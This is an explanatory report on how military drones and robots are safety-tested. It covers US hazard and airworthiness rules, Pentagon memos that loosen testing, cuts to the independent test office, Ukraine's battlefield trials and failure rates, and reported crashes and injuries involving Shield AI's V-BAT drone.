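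Grading a hazard over the life of one machine can make disposable drones look safer than they are. An attack drone with the same bad controller and no parachute might fly for only five hours before soldiers use it up. Its expected deaths would be 0.00005, which is remote, so its risk would be Serious, while the original surveillance drone's was High. But a unit would need 80 attack drones to fly the same 400 hours, and the expected deaths would again be 0.004. The standard also describes each probability level for a whole fleet, and engineers who use those descriptions can help correct for this. In a fleet of 10,000 surveillance drones with parachutes, 0.0004 expected deaths per drone means about four deaths.

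Engineers can rarely estimate a failure rate for software, so the standard sets how thoroughly they must check it. Software needs the most checking when it controls something dangerous and no person or other system can step in. Engineers must then analyze its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. This is hard to do for a neural network. Engineers can read conventional flight code line by line, but a network that recognizes obstacles consists mostly of learned numbers, and they can tell little from those numbers about when it will miss a person.

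### Airworthiness, release and realistic tests

Military aircraft don't need the FAA's approval because each service approves its own. The U.S. Air Force's *Airworthiness (AW) Risk Assessment and Acceptance* covers programs that buy, lease, modify or operate aircraft, and uses MIL-STD-882E to assess their risks. Under an older Air Force bulletin, the airworthiness authority may approve a design only after that assessment. The service that wants the aircraft also decides whether it is safe, though the engineers who approve it are not the managers who buy it. The Army also requires materiel release, in which it confirms that equipment is safe, suited to its purpose and maintainable before issuing it to units.

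The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes several kinds of tests in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025). Contractors and the government carry out developmental tests while engineers can still change the design. Operational testing comes later, traditionally on machines from the first small production run. Ordinary users try the system under realistic conditions to find out whether it works and is practical to use. Live-fire tests show how well the system destroys targets and survives attack.

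The services run most of these tests, and an independent Pentagon office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees the operational and live-fire ones. Congress created the office in 1983 after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam. By law, major programs need its approval for their operational test plans. The office can also oversee smaller programs, but it may never learn of a small order of drones. So for most small robots, the hazard analysis and the service's own approvals were always the more important safeguards.

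### Weapons that choose their own targets

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires an additional review process for armed robots that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Senior officials must review such a weapon before development and again before fielding, unless it is exempt. One exemption covers certain operator-supervised defenses against incoming attacks. The directive doesn't cover unarmed robots, however autonomous they are.

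DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes a letter in which Senator Ruben Gallego summarizes what the procedures must ensure. The weapon should work as its users expect, stay within a set area, let users stop it, and resist an enemy's attempts to manipulate it. A maker of warehouse robots might want the same four properties, though it would be guarding against hackers rather than a military enemy.

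Outsiders can't tell how strict these reviews are in practice, or whether they have stopped several bad designs or approved everything. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon.

The directive's future is uncertain. On June 5, 2026, a White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days and review it every year thereafter. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. The deadline passed on September 3, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the latest public one. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or restricted commanders' judgment over the use of force. Senator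 Mark Kelly has added a provision on human authority over lethal force to the Senate's annual defense bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

### What changed for small drones

*Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance* (2025), a July 10 memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, orders the service secretaries to exempt drones of up to 55 pounds from their airworthiness and release requirements, "with few exceptions." Hegseth argued that small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes," and units now account for them as consumables, like ammunition.

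The memo also moves decisions down the ranks. Colonels and Navy captains may buy, test and train with small drones that comply with the law, including laboratory prototypes and drones that troops built themselves. They may also test small, non-lethal autonomous drones in controlled environments. Joint minimum training standards no longer apply to small-drone operators, so each service decides what its operators must know.

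The airworthiness exemption has a civilian parallel, since most small commercial drones don't need approval either. However, soldiers may fly their drones far out of sight, in crowded airspace and with explosives on board.

Hegseth also gave boards that review requests to arm a small drone 30 days to respond, and said battery certification should take no more than a week. A lithium battery can catch fire if someone crushes, short-circuits or overcharges it, and a laboratory can test for all of these in days. Wear takes longer to test. If a full charge and discharge takes three hours, a week allows at most 56 cycles on one battery, while a unit may expect hundreds. Testers could use earlier data on the same cells to estimate wear, and wear hardly matters for a drone that flies once.

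Hegseth wants software updates within hours of an automated cybersecurity check, and data collected daily so AI models can be retrained overnight. If retraining made an obstacle detector worse at detecting people, a cybersecurity check for tampering wouldn't reveal it. Engineers would have to test for that after every update, or limit what the model can do when it is wrong.

The change to performance ratings is the one most likely to affect people's habits. Hegseth wants to rate contracting officers and program executives by "speed of delivery, flexibility, and responsiveness," with no mention of safety. Program executive officers have also been the officials who formally accept Serious risks. An official rated this way has a career reason to accept the drone with the faulty controller and no comparable reason to send it back. This makes the user representative's power to refuse agreement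 a more important check where the old procedure still applies.

The memo leaves some safeguards in place. It does not cancel MIL-STD-882E, so contracts can still require a hazard analysis, although the services must change or delete policies that overregulate small drones. Large purchases still need prior testing and approval from a general, an admiral or an equivalent civilian. Hegseth also wants to expand the Blue List, the Pentagon's list of drones, parts and software it has approved for purchase. The list is meant to include user ratings, test results and lessons from training. If units fill it in honestly, one unit could learn of a fault from another in time to avoid an accident.

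### Testing as an obstacle to AI

Hegseth applied similar reasoning to military AI in a January 2026 memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He told the military to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment." He didn't define alignment, but AI researchers usually use the word for whether a system pursues the goals its makers or users intend.

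In the memo, Hegseth also calls for the military to "eliminate blockers" and lists "test and evaluation and certification" alongside data sharing, contracting and hiring. He probably counted testing rules among the obstacles, since the sentence ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding," though it could also mean removing whatever gets in the way of testing. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. It can't waive operational testing of major programs, which Congress wrote into law, but it can waive a hazard analysis or an airworthiness approval that only Pentagon policy requires.

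This memo covers AI models generally, including chatbots for office staff and software that helps plan campaigns, and contains no rules for robots. Hegseth wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release. That schedule may be reasonable for a program that summarizes documents, because a reader can catch its mistakes. If a contractor installed a new model in a ground vehicle on the same schedule, a mistake might go unnoticed until the vehicle put someone in danger. The memo does list autonomy among the fields that must "push the pace," so its effect on robots will depend on how program managers apply it.

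### The test office after the cuts

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the independent test office. From January to June 2026, GAO examined the results. According to Military Times, the cuts reduced the office from 126 authorized civilian positions to 30, and it later recovered to 45. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that only 106 of the original 126 positions were filled before the cuts. The team figures in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) add up to 89 positions before the cuts, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. By January 2026, the office had lost roughly half to two-thirds of its civilian positions, depending on the starting figure.

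The cuts were uneven. The team for land and expeditionary warfare, which presumably covers most ground robots, fell from 19 positions to 5. The cyber team had almost recovered, with 9 of its original 10 positions. Staff also told GAO they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which matters for drones because jamming can cut their radio links and satellite navigation.

The office also oversees fewer weapons. Its oversight list held between 237 and 266 programs for four years, then shrank by 35% in fiscal 2025, from 265 to 173. Some of the removed programs had finished testing, some had merged or ended, and the office decided that others no longer needed its oversight. The workload still grew, from two or three programs per civilian position before the staff cuts to nearly four afterward.

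Fast-track programs get the least attention. Under the "middle tier of acquisition," the Pentagon skips many of the usual steps to prototype or field a weapon within about five years. As of February 2026, the office was overseeing 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more. Staff worried that the services might use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. The cuts don't fully explain the low coverage, because the law does not explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track programs.

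GAO concluded that the cuts limit how widely and deeply the office can oversee testing. Part of the evidence came from the office's own staff, who had an interest in keeping their colleagues, but the staffing figures also support the conclusion. GAO warned of a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented problems, though it did not identify a weapon that had.

The Pentagon has defended the reorganization as a way to remove duplicated work and give the services more authority, according to MeriTalk's *DoD Downsizing Operational Test and Evaluation Office*. Hegseth estimated that it would save more than $300 million a year. The services have their own testers, so shrinking the central office won't necessarily reduce testing, but it leaves fewer people who can challenge a service's conclusions about a weapon the service wants to buy.

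### The case for speed and the reply

Hegseth mainly argues that delay endangers troops. In the drone memo, he wrote that drones had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine, that America's adversaries were building millions of cheap ones, and that US units lacked the small drones they needed. "Our major risk is risk-avoidance," he concluded. In a November 2025 speech, he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." That means the Pentagon would accept more failed purchases so that soldiers would face less danger in combat.

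Another argument is that the people closest to the risk should decide. Hegseth wants frontline personnel to modify drones within 24 hours because they bear the greatest risk. A colonel whose soldiers need a drone next month may judge the danger of waiting better than a distant engineer, and will have to face the soldiers if the drone hurts someone.

GAO's figures support the complaint about delay. In June 2025, the Pentagon expected 79 of its major programs to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, up from 10 years for 82 programs in 2019. Few small drones would still be useful after 12 years of development. Program managers often blame delays on problems found in testing.

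But GAO disagrees with them about the cause. Its auditors compare testing to a canary in a coal mine because tests reveal that a program's initial plans were unrealistically optimistic. A manager who skips the test will finish sooner, but soldiers will receive a machine with the same flaws.

Critics also doubt that acquisition risk and operational risk can be traded so neatly. In a letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross cite the M16, a rifle that soldiers found jammed in combat. Congress gave the test office responsibility for live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armored vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). The Army wanted the vehicle and was also the main source of information about its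 faults.

The letter also criticizes the test office for removing its annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this a security measure, but the Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, found that the files were still on the site in mid-August, without links to them.

Hegseth and GAO agree on several practices and disagree mostly about independent oversight. GAO wants the Pentagon to involve testers early, test repeatedly as a design changes, use digital models of machines, and keep asking users for feedback. Hegseth's drone memo also favors digital models and user ratings, along with small purchases every few months. But in November 2025 Hegseth ordered less independent oversight, while GAO's auditors think the test office now has too few people for the job.

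There is a good case for fielding a drone quickly when its faults appear early and the people who choose it bear the consequences. Soldiers who fly a cheap drone over an empty range will soon learn that its motor fails. They are much less likely to find that its battery becomes dangerous after 200 charges, or that its obstacle detector misses people in fog. Finding such faults takes planned tests, and the people these faults hurt may have had no say in buying the drone.

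### What the rules permit and what units do

The memos do not show how commanders have used these permissions. A colonel who may buy a prototype without an airworthiness approval can still test it for a month, and a cautious service can keep the exceptions broad. Range officers must still keep aircraft away from one another and from people. Even under the old rules, officials could accept High risks, so a drone that went through the full procedure was not necessarily safe.

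Practice also seems to have changed more slowly than policy. Hegseth wanted every squad to have cheap, expendable drones by the end of 2026. In September 2026, he was still proposing the Autonomous Warfare Command to overcome obstacles to fielding drones in large numbers. Vincent reports that Owen West, the point of contact listed in the drone memo, leads the project, and that planners are seeking "service-like authorities" for the command. If Congress agrees, these might include some power over drone testing.

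Unit test records would show much more than the memos do. They could show how long a new drone flew before soldiers trained underneath it, what faults turned up, and how often a commander rejected a drone.

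## How does the war in Ukraine test drones, and how much failure does it accept?

Ukrainian soldiers do much of their drone testing in combat, and they keep using small attack drones that miss more often than they hit. In the best first-hand record, one team hit its target on 43% of its flights. An army can accept that failure rate when a drone costs about $500 and falls on a battlefield, but a delivery company flying over a city could not.

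### The war and its drones in late 2026

Almost five years into Russia's full-scale invasion, both sides depend on drones. Ukraine expects to produce about 7 million of them in 2026, up from about 2 million in 2024, according to Meduza's *Why Ukraine’s defense industry may have hit a ceiling* (2026). In July, President Volodymyr Zelensky said the country produces 10 million a year and set a target of 20 million, according to Struck-Feshchenko's *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year* (2026). Some of the gap may come from counting what factories could make instead of what they deliver. In January, the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) put the country's capacity at more than 8 million first-person-view (FPV) drones a year. The pilot of an FPV drone wears goggles that show the view from its camera and usually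 flies it into the target, where it explodes.

Purchases are rising quickly too. Ukraine's defense ministry said in October that its procurement agency had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 (Powers, 2026, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*). Russia also keeps changing its weapons. Ukraine's prime minister warned that Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered attack drones in November, which are faster and harder to intercept than the older propeller-driven ones (Myronyshena, 2026, *Russia could launch 6,500 jet-powered Shahed-type drones at Ukraine in November*).

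### From a complaint at the front to a new version

Suppose Russian troops start jamming the frequency that a Ukrainian team uses for video, and its pilots lose the picture two kilometers short of their targets. The pilots describe the problem to the maker and send footage. The maker may be able to change the frequency with a software update, which takes days, or may have to fit a different transmitter, which takes weeks. The team then flies a few of the modified drones, on a range or in combat, and reports back. If they work, the maker builds more.

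Makers and units now routinely test drones in combat. Meduza reports that startups test products on the front line and refine them to suit the military. In November 2026, the manufacturer Roboneers gave its BULLDOG drone a first combat trial with the 23rd Mechanized Brigade, according to Militarnyi's *ROBONEERS' BULLDOG Drone Completes First Combat Trials with the 23rd Brigade* (2026). Some foreign makers keep engineers in Ukraine for the same purpose.

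This arrangement moves much of the testing from the maker to the user. Business Insider's *Not All Mid-Range Drones, Ukraine’s New Ace, Arrive War-Ready* (2026) describes a pilot, call sign Spring, who has tested more than ten types of mid-range strike drone for her unit. The makers considered these drones finished, but some developed severe problems before they left the testing range. Spring has to fit the testing around her time at the front. A civilian buyer would normally expect the maker to find such faults before delivery, and would return the product.

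Bigger changes can take months. The American company Shield AI donated V-BAT surveillance drones to Ukraine and found that they could not operate where the enemy jammed their radio and satellite navigation. Its engineers needed about eight months to add software that lets the drone navigate on its own (Mathews, 2025, *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield*).

Ukraine flies many drones, but they come in so many designs that a rare fault in any one design could take months to appear. Early in the war, volunteers raised money for units that the state had undersupplied, and many drones came from home workshops. OSW (2025), a Polish research institute, found that the resulting drones varied widely in type, assembly method and quality. If Ukraine flew all 7 million of this year's drones, it would fly about 19,000 a day. If they all shared one design, a fault that affects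 one flight in 10,000 would appear about twice a day. If the flights were split equally among 500 designs, each design would fly about 38 times a day, and the same fault would take about nine months to appear once in any one of them. By then the maker would probably have changed the design several times.

Drone crashes are also harder to investigate than civil aircraft crashes, where investigators examine the wreckage. An attack drone usually ends up in pieces behind enemy lines, so its maker has to rely on video and the pilot's memory, which may not show whether a receiver was jammed or broken.

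### Brave1's trials

Brave1, the Ukrainian government's hub for defense technology, brings makers, soldiers and state buyers together. In July 2025 it opened its services to companies from allied countries under the name "Test in Ukraine" (Euronews, 2025). A company can attend the trials and adjust its product, or hand it to Brave1's specialists and receive a report, according to UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government outlet. Within weeks, 45 foreign companies had applied. Brave1's head told UNITED24 Media that they would not have to "wait months for testing permits."

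That speed attracts established firms as well as startups. In summer 2026, Airbus's defense division signed a memorandum with Brave1 on testing its technology in Ukraine (РБК-Україна, *Airbus тестуватиме свої технології в Україні*). The European Union has also started a program in which Brave1 helps decide which technologies the military needs and winning teams advance to field trials (European Defence Agency, *BraveTech EU*). Ukrainian ideas about what makes a good test may therefore spread to European companies that never sell drones to Ukraine.

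Brave1 also runs competitive trials. In one from September 2026, seven companies entered drones that guide themselves during the last part of an attack. According to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, each drone had to fly two kilometers, lock on to a moving, lightly armored vehicle from at least 500 meters away, and hit it while the pilot kept both hands off the controls. A team passed if it hit the vehicle in at least two of three attempts. Six of the seven passed, and the ministry recommended their systems for purchase.

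Three attempts say little about one drone. If a drone's true chance of a hit is *p*, it passes with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³

so a drone that hits half the time passes half the time, and one that hits only 30% of the time still passes about 22% of the time. The results say more about the seven drones together. If each had hit half the time, six or more would have passed only about 6% of the time. A pass rate of six in seven fits a typical hit rate of about three in four, on a range, against one kind of target.

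This is close to the 80% hit rate that developers were already claiming for AI guidance in 2025. A drone commander in Ukraine's National Guard, who gave his name as Michael, disputed that AI was an improvement. He said that a skilled pilot with good equipment could do as well, and that the target had to stand out clearly from its background (Euromaidan Press, 2025, summarizing a Forbes article). Hits using AI guidance rose tenfold between January and early September 2026, according to the Ukrainian magazine Компьютерное Обозрение's *Міноборони та Brave1 провели масштабне випробування БпЛА з АІ-донаведенням*. The ministry said that a person still decides whether to attack.

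The trial has strengths as a testing norm because a state body set one scenario for everybody and announced the pass mark, which is more than most humanoid makers face. But the pass mark counted hits on the right vehicle. To test safety near bystanders, the organizers would also need to put a bus or an ambulance on the range and count how often the drone locked on to it.

Brave1 has also put ground robots through a shared trial. More than 70 machines from 50 Ukrainian makers attempted an unfamiliar 10-kilometer route while testers jammed them on changing frequencies, and most finished, according to Defence Blog's *Ukraine runs largest ground drone trial yet*. The machines also had to carry heavy loads. These robots resemble civilian machines more closely than attack drones do, and they often work beside the soldiers they supply. An army cares if a robot runs over the person unloading it,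 so military and civilian buyers should want similar protection against such accidents.

A good result in these trials is worth a lot of money. Ukraine's defense ministry has simplified its approval procedure for new drones and directs about 80% of its resources to products that have proved effective in combat, according to Korabelov.info's *Next-generation Ukrainian FPV drones strike targets at 25 km despite electronic warfare*. Makers without a state contract can qualify through range tests. Buying what has worked is sensible, but it gives makers little reason to fix faults that the buyer doesn't count, as do the milestones in a Pentagon prototype agreement.

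### Battlefield data for training AI

Ukraine also uses its combat footage to train AI. Its Avengers AI Labs platform holds more than 5 million labeled battlefield frames, along with sensor data on tanks, artillery, infantry and drones (Livingstone, 2026, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*). Ukraine's defense ministry says systems trained on the data analyze more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*).

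Britain became the first foreign country with access to Ukraine's data under an agreement signed in August 2026. The British government has invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for it, especially in machines that must work when radio links or satellite navigation fail. The companies work inside a secure system and cannot download the data. To protect its soldiers, Ukraine anonymizes the data and delays its release.

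Such footage is valuable for civilian robots because it captures conditions that engineers would struggle to stage, such as smoke, mud, darkness and camera damage. But it is labeled for military use. A network trained to find infantry learns to recognize people who are armed, in uniform and often hiding. A developer whose delivery robot needs to recognize a child in a raincoat would have to collect and label those pictures separately.

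### How often small attack drones hit

Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, served for six months in 2024 and 2025 with an FPV team in the Donbas, in one of the most active sectors of the front, and kept count of its results. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here’s Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (Jajcay, 2025), he reports that 43% of the team's flights ended with the drone hitting the intended target and exploding. When he includes missions the team declined because of weather, faults or jamming, the rate falls to between 20% and 30%. These rates imply that the team declined about 43 to 115 missions for every 100 it flew.

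Jajcay also recorded why flights failed. The last row of this table is what remains after subtracting the others:

| Result | Per 100 flights |
|---|---|
| Hit the target and exploded | 43 |
| Lost to enemy jamming | 31 |
| Lost to unannounced jamming by Ukrainian forces | About 3 |
| Lost to interference from another drone | At least 3 |
| Hit the target, but the warhead did not explode | About 10 |
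| Other failures, such as crashes, dead batteries and lost signals | About 10 |

Jamming caused most of the failures in flight, but defects look much more important once the drones that never took off are included. About a quarter of all the drones had a technical fault that prevented takeoff, most often in the radio receiver or video transmitter. If the team could repair none of them, it would need about 133 drones to make 100 flights. It would lose about 43 to known defects, 33 on the ground and 10 with dud warheads, and 34 to jamming. The team fixed some drones with software updates, so the actual number of defect losses was lower, but defects may have wasted about as many drones as jamming did.

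A maker predicting how its robot would behave in a warehouse could reasonably ignore much of the drone loss from jamming, because nobody jams warehouse robots on purpose. Defects such as bad solder joints still matter, because they cause failures in warehouses as well as in combat.

One team's log cannot represent the whole front, and the technology has changed since 2025. Jamming was worse for many drones early in the war. Anduril says jamming left many with hit rates of only 10% to 15% (Chomsky, *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*), but its own drones struggled in Ukraine, so it has an interest in describing conditions as hard for everyone. Long-range drones are a separate case because air defenses shoot many of them down. Ukrainian officers told researchers from RUSI, a British defense institute, that about 10 of every 100 to 150 get through in attacks on well-defended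 sites (Militarnyi, *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*).

Other Ukrainians have complained of far more defects. In September 2025, Serhii Sternenko, a volunteer who raises money for drones, said that up to 60% of the FPV drones ordered by the state were unusable or needed rework (Ukrainska Pravda, *Up to 60% of state-ordered FPV drones unusable or require reworking*, 2025). NV's *Most government-ordered FPV drones are unusable or need overhaul, Sternenko says* reports that he blamed delivery delays of one to six months and the General Staff's control over specifications, and that he complained of motors attached the wrong way. His figure therefore seems to include both badly built drones and well-built ones that arrived too late to be useful. Sternenko supplied drones separately from the state, so he had a reason to think poorly of the state's,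 although he has since become an adviser to the defense minister.

Larger drones have warhead problems too. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces, Robert Brovdi, accused Ukrainian manufacturers of making poor-quality warheads after his troops used six drones with 100-kilogram warheads on a building that he thought should have required only two (Defence Blog, *Ukraine’s top drone commander calls out warhead quality problems*).

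Some drones trail a fiber-optic cable, so radio jamming doesn't affect them. They made up at most 15% of drones along the front in January 2026, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026), and soldiers complained of shortages and uneven quality. Without jamming, defects and snagged cables cause a larger share of their failures. Ukraine's defense industry association has asked for mandatory quality control in a purchase of hundreds of thousands of these drones, warning that the army might otherwise get the cheapest models, which are unfit for combat (*NAUDI has highlighted critical risks associated with procurement of fibre-optic FPV drones*). The association's members would also benefit if the ministry stopped choosing drones by price.

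A few failures come from limits on a service the drones depend on, rather than from jamming or defects. In November 2026, new speed limits on Starshield, SpaceX's satellite service for governments, disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Russian drones. After three days, every mission that used the service had reportedly failed (Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). Civilian robots that depend on one company's network could fail in the same way, so their makers would need to decide in advance what the robots should do when that happens.

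### Why a buyer accepts so many failures

A commander who wants to destroy targets cares about the cost of each hit more than the reliability of each drone. If a drone costs *c* and hits with probability *p*, the average cost per hit is *c*/*p*. Here is an illustrative comparison, with a low hit rate for the cheap drone:

| | Cheap drone | Expensive drone |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $500 | $50,000 |
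| Hit rate | 15% | 90% |
| Average cost per hit | About $3,300 | About $55,600 |

The cheap drone fails 85% of the time but costs about one-seventeenth as much per hit as the expensive one. Its hit rate would have to fall below 1% before the expensive drone cost less per hit. At Jajcay's 43% hit rate, a $500 drone costs about $1,200 per hit, or about $1,600 if a quarter of the drones never take off.

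Cost per hit leaves out the time each hit takes and the contribution of other weapons. Jajcay's flights took about 15 minutes from request to strike in good conditions, so at a 15% hit rate a team would need an average of about 100 minutes of flying per hit. It would also have a 20% chance of missing ten times in a row. The target may have left by then, or the enemy may have found the pilot. Most of the team's flights were also second strikes on targets that another weapon had already hit, often a mortar whose shells cost less than $100. Jajcay concludes that NATO armies should spend their money on mortars and a smaller number of better drones. The US Marine Corps has bought attack drones that cost much more than FPVs, and Small Wars Journal (2026) defends the choice by arguing that factors such as supply and upkeep matter as well as price.

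These arguments are all about what the buyer gets for the money. They leave out harm to other people, which is reasonable enough over trenches in an empty field. But if a company attempted 1,000 deliveries a day with drones that fail 85% of the time, it would have 850 failures a day. If every failure were a fall, and one fall in 500 killed somebody, about 1.7 people would die each day, or roughly 620 a year. Even with a 99.9% success rate, the company would have one fall a day and kill someone about every 16 months.

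Adding that harm to the calculation can reverse the buyer's choice. Let *h* be the average harm that one failure does to other people, in dollars. The cost per success becomes

(*c* + (1 − *p*)*h*) / *p*

For the two drones in the table, the expensive one costs less per success once *h* exceeds $9,400. If a death counts as a $10 million loss and one fall in 500 is fatal, *h* is $20,000. The cheap drone then costs about $117,000 per success and the expensive one about $58,000. Neither could deliver food at a profit, but the expensive drone now costs less only because the calculation includes harm to people on the ground.

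The same correction applies during a war. Villagers live near parts of the front, and a buyer who ignores the risk to them will choose cheaper drones than one who considers it.

### What "combat-proven" establishes

When makers call a product "combat-proven," the label can rest on serious evidence. After Shield AI reworked its V-BAT drone, Ukrainian testers tried to bring it down with seven jammers over two days. They then sent it on a 60-mile mission through jammed airspace, where it found a Russian missile system, and Ukrainian forces hit the system with a rocket. Shield AI says that V-BATs flew more than 35 missions in Ukraine in 2025. A police force or coast guard could fairly conclude that the V-BAT copes well with lost signals and is therefore safer for people below than a drone that falls when its satellite navigation fails.

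The same record is little evidence of whether the drone is safe for people standing next to it. During a US Navy test in 2024, a V-BAT tipped over, and a sailor who rushed to catch it grabbed the propeller and lost the tips of three fingers. The Navy's investigators found two problems that a jamming trial could not have revealed: Shield AI's briefing lacked sufficient emergency instructions, and its training for this situation included no practical exercises.

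Thirty-five missions are also too few to show that injuries are rare. Even if none of them had injured anyone, that would give 95% confidence only that injuries occur on fewer than about one mission in 12.

For many other products, the phrase means less. It can refer to one trial with one brigade, and it can be used without giving the number of flights or failures. Ukraine's forces recorded 819,737 video-confirmed drone strikes in 2025, according to DroneXL (2026). This is excellent evidence that drones are effective, but calculating a success rate would also require the number of launches, which the national figures leave out.

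A civilian buyer could learn much more from a drone's combat record by asking for the current version's flight hours, a list of every time it fell or moved without a command, and how close unprotected people were each time.

### Harm from malfunctions

There appears to be no public count of Ukrainian operators, workshop workers or civilians hurt by malfunctioning drones. Such injuries could be common and still go uncounted, because soldiers under fire have more urgent things to do than record them, the authorities have reasons to keep weapon faults secret, and it can be hard to tell a malfunction from an enemy attack.

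Some of the hazards are clear from how people use the drones. An FPV drone can carry up to 1.5 kilograms of explosive, and Ukrainian infantry sometimes switch on portable jammers when they hear one, without waiting to learn whose it is. Jajcay describes drones falling out of the sky because of his own side's jamming, though he does not report that they hurt anyone.

Dud warheads remain dangerous long after an attack. Jajcay's team had about 10 duds for every 43 successful hits. If that ratio held for all the strikes Ukraine confirmed in 2025, the drones would have left about 190,000 unexploded warheads behind. The real number could be far lower, since the strikes involved many kinds of drones and munitions, but even 19,000 would be a serious danger to the farmers and clearance crews who later work on that land.

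For workshop staff, the best-documented danger is Russian attack. In April 2025, two drones hit a Kyiv hangar where 30 Shield AI employees had been working two weeks earlier. Nobody was hurt because the company had moved them. OSW points out that small, scattered workshops are harder to target. But they may also be harder to inspect for unsafe storage of batteries and explosives, which could put workers at greater risk of accidents.

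### Civilian products from the war

Few civilian robots have clearly come out of the drone war so far. The nearest documented example is a sensor that uses buried fiber-optic cables to detect intruders, which a pilot project under the British agreement is developing with Ukrainian data and UK technology. It will go first to a military site, and the UK government's *New partnership set to see the UK and Ukraine develop battle winning* (2026) suggests that airports, prisons, railways and energy plants could use it later. A false alarm would send a guard to check for no reason, so even a high failure rate would do little physical harm. A second project is exploring low-power AI chips for drones and robots, and those chips could end up in machines that move among people.

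Companies are moving abroad faster than their products are. Ark Robotics, which makes ground robots, has opened its headquarters and a factory in Estonia, and Swarmer, which writes software for autonomous drones, is now based in Texas. Meduza attributes such moves to the search for money and safer places to build. If these companies take on civilian customers, engineers who learned to ship a fix within days will be writing the software those customers use.

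Mine clearance is the most obvious civilian use for what ground-robot makers have learned, and Ukraine will need mine-clearing robots for decades. But these robots are poor evidence that lessons from this war carry over to civilian products, because companies such as Croatia's DOK-ING were selling remote-controlled clearance machines long before 2022. Civilian clearance also has to be more thorough than military clearance. An army that urgently needs a path may accept a few missed mines because more people could die if it waits, while a farmer who will plow the same field every year needs the machine, and the people who check its work, to find nearly all of them.

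## What do the accident records of new defense robot makers show?

Accident records for new defense robot makers are incomplete, but they include at least one very high crash rate. Shield AI reportedly lost about a quarter of its own fleet of upgraded V-BAT drones in 18 months. Some early military drones from older companies crashed about as often, so a high rate alone doesn't prove that a startup is careless. The stronger evidence of a safety problem involves people near the machines and staff who raised concerns, though some of it is allegations that no court has tested.

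### Shield AI's crashes and injuries

The V-BAT takes off and lands vertically and costs about $1 million. Jeans's *Drone crashes and severed fingers*, a Reuters investigation published on June 5, 2026, draws on interviews with 21 former employees, industry executives and investors, and on company presentations, a lawsuit and a whistleblower complaint.

Two people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that crashes during testing or training had destroyed more than 50 of about 200 upgraded V-BAT drones in Shield AI's internal fleet. One crash started a grass fire in Texas that burned more than 40 acres. In February 2026, after a cluster of crashes, Shield AI announced it was pausing flights for several weeks to find the causes. The company did not comment on the losses in its own fleet. It said its customers had had only 10 "operational mishaps" since early 2025, and that such mishaps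 are common for a drone like the V-BAT.

V-BAT propellers have also injured two people's hands. After a US sailor lost the tips of three fingers in 2024, Shield AI fitted new landing gear and put warning stickers near the propeller. Its cofounder Ryan Tseng later called the result "a radically better airplane." On May 12, 2026, during a company training exercise on a boat off Texas, a V-BAT propeller severed two fingers of a Romanian navy official and fractured a third. Shield AI blamed an unspecified violation of safety procedures and denied that the product was defective. Romania's defense ministry said it was too early to assign fault. Neither the company nor the ministry disclosed the injury publicly until Reuters reported it, according to UK Defence Journal.

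The new landing gear may well make the drone less likely to tip over, and it is a design change, which the Pentagon's system safety standard ranks above warnings and procedures. The warning stickers, and the procedures that someone allegedly broke in 2026, only work if a person near a spinning propeller follows them. Whatever Romania's investigators conclude, a second injury to someone's hand is a good reason for the maker to look for a better guard or an automatic shut-off.

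The most alarming test took place in July 2025, when two Shield AI employees flew a Cessna near a V-BAT drone during a trial of a system that lets the drone detect and avoid other aircraft. They had to steer away when they realized that the drone had not detected them. One employee's young son was also on board. Reuters had two sources for the near miss and the child's presence. A lawsuit by Jacob Miller, a former product manager, also alleges that the flight was unauthorized, that the evasive maneuver injured the child, and that the company refused to report the incident and promoted the pilot, according to Claims Journal (2026).

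At least three Shield AI employees who had raised safety concerns over 18 months were fired or left, people with knowledge of the matter told Reuters. These departures don't establish retaliation, since people leave startups for many reasons. In 2025 the company hired a law firm to investigate concerns about air safety and a hostile work environment, but Reuters could not determine what the law firm found.

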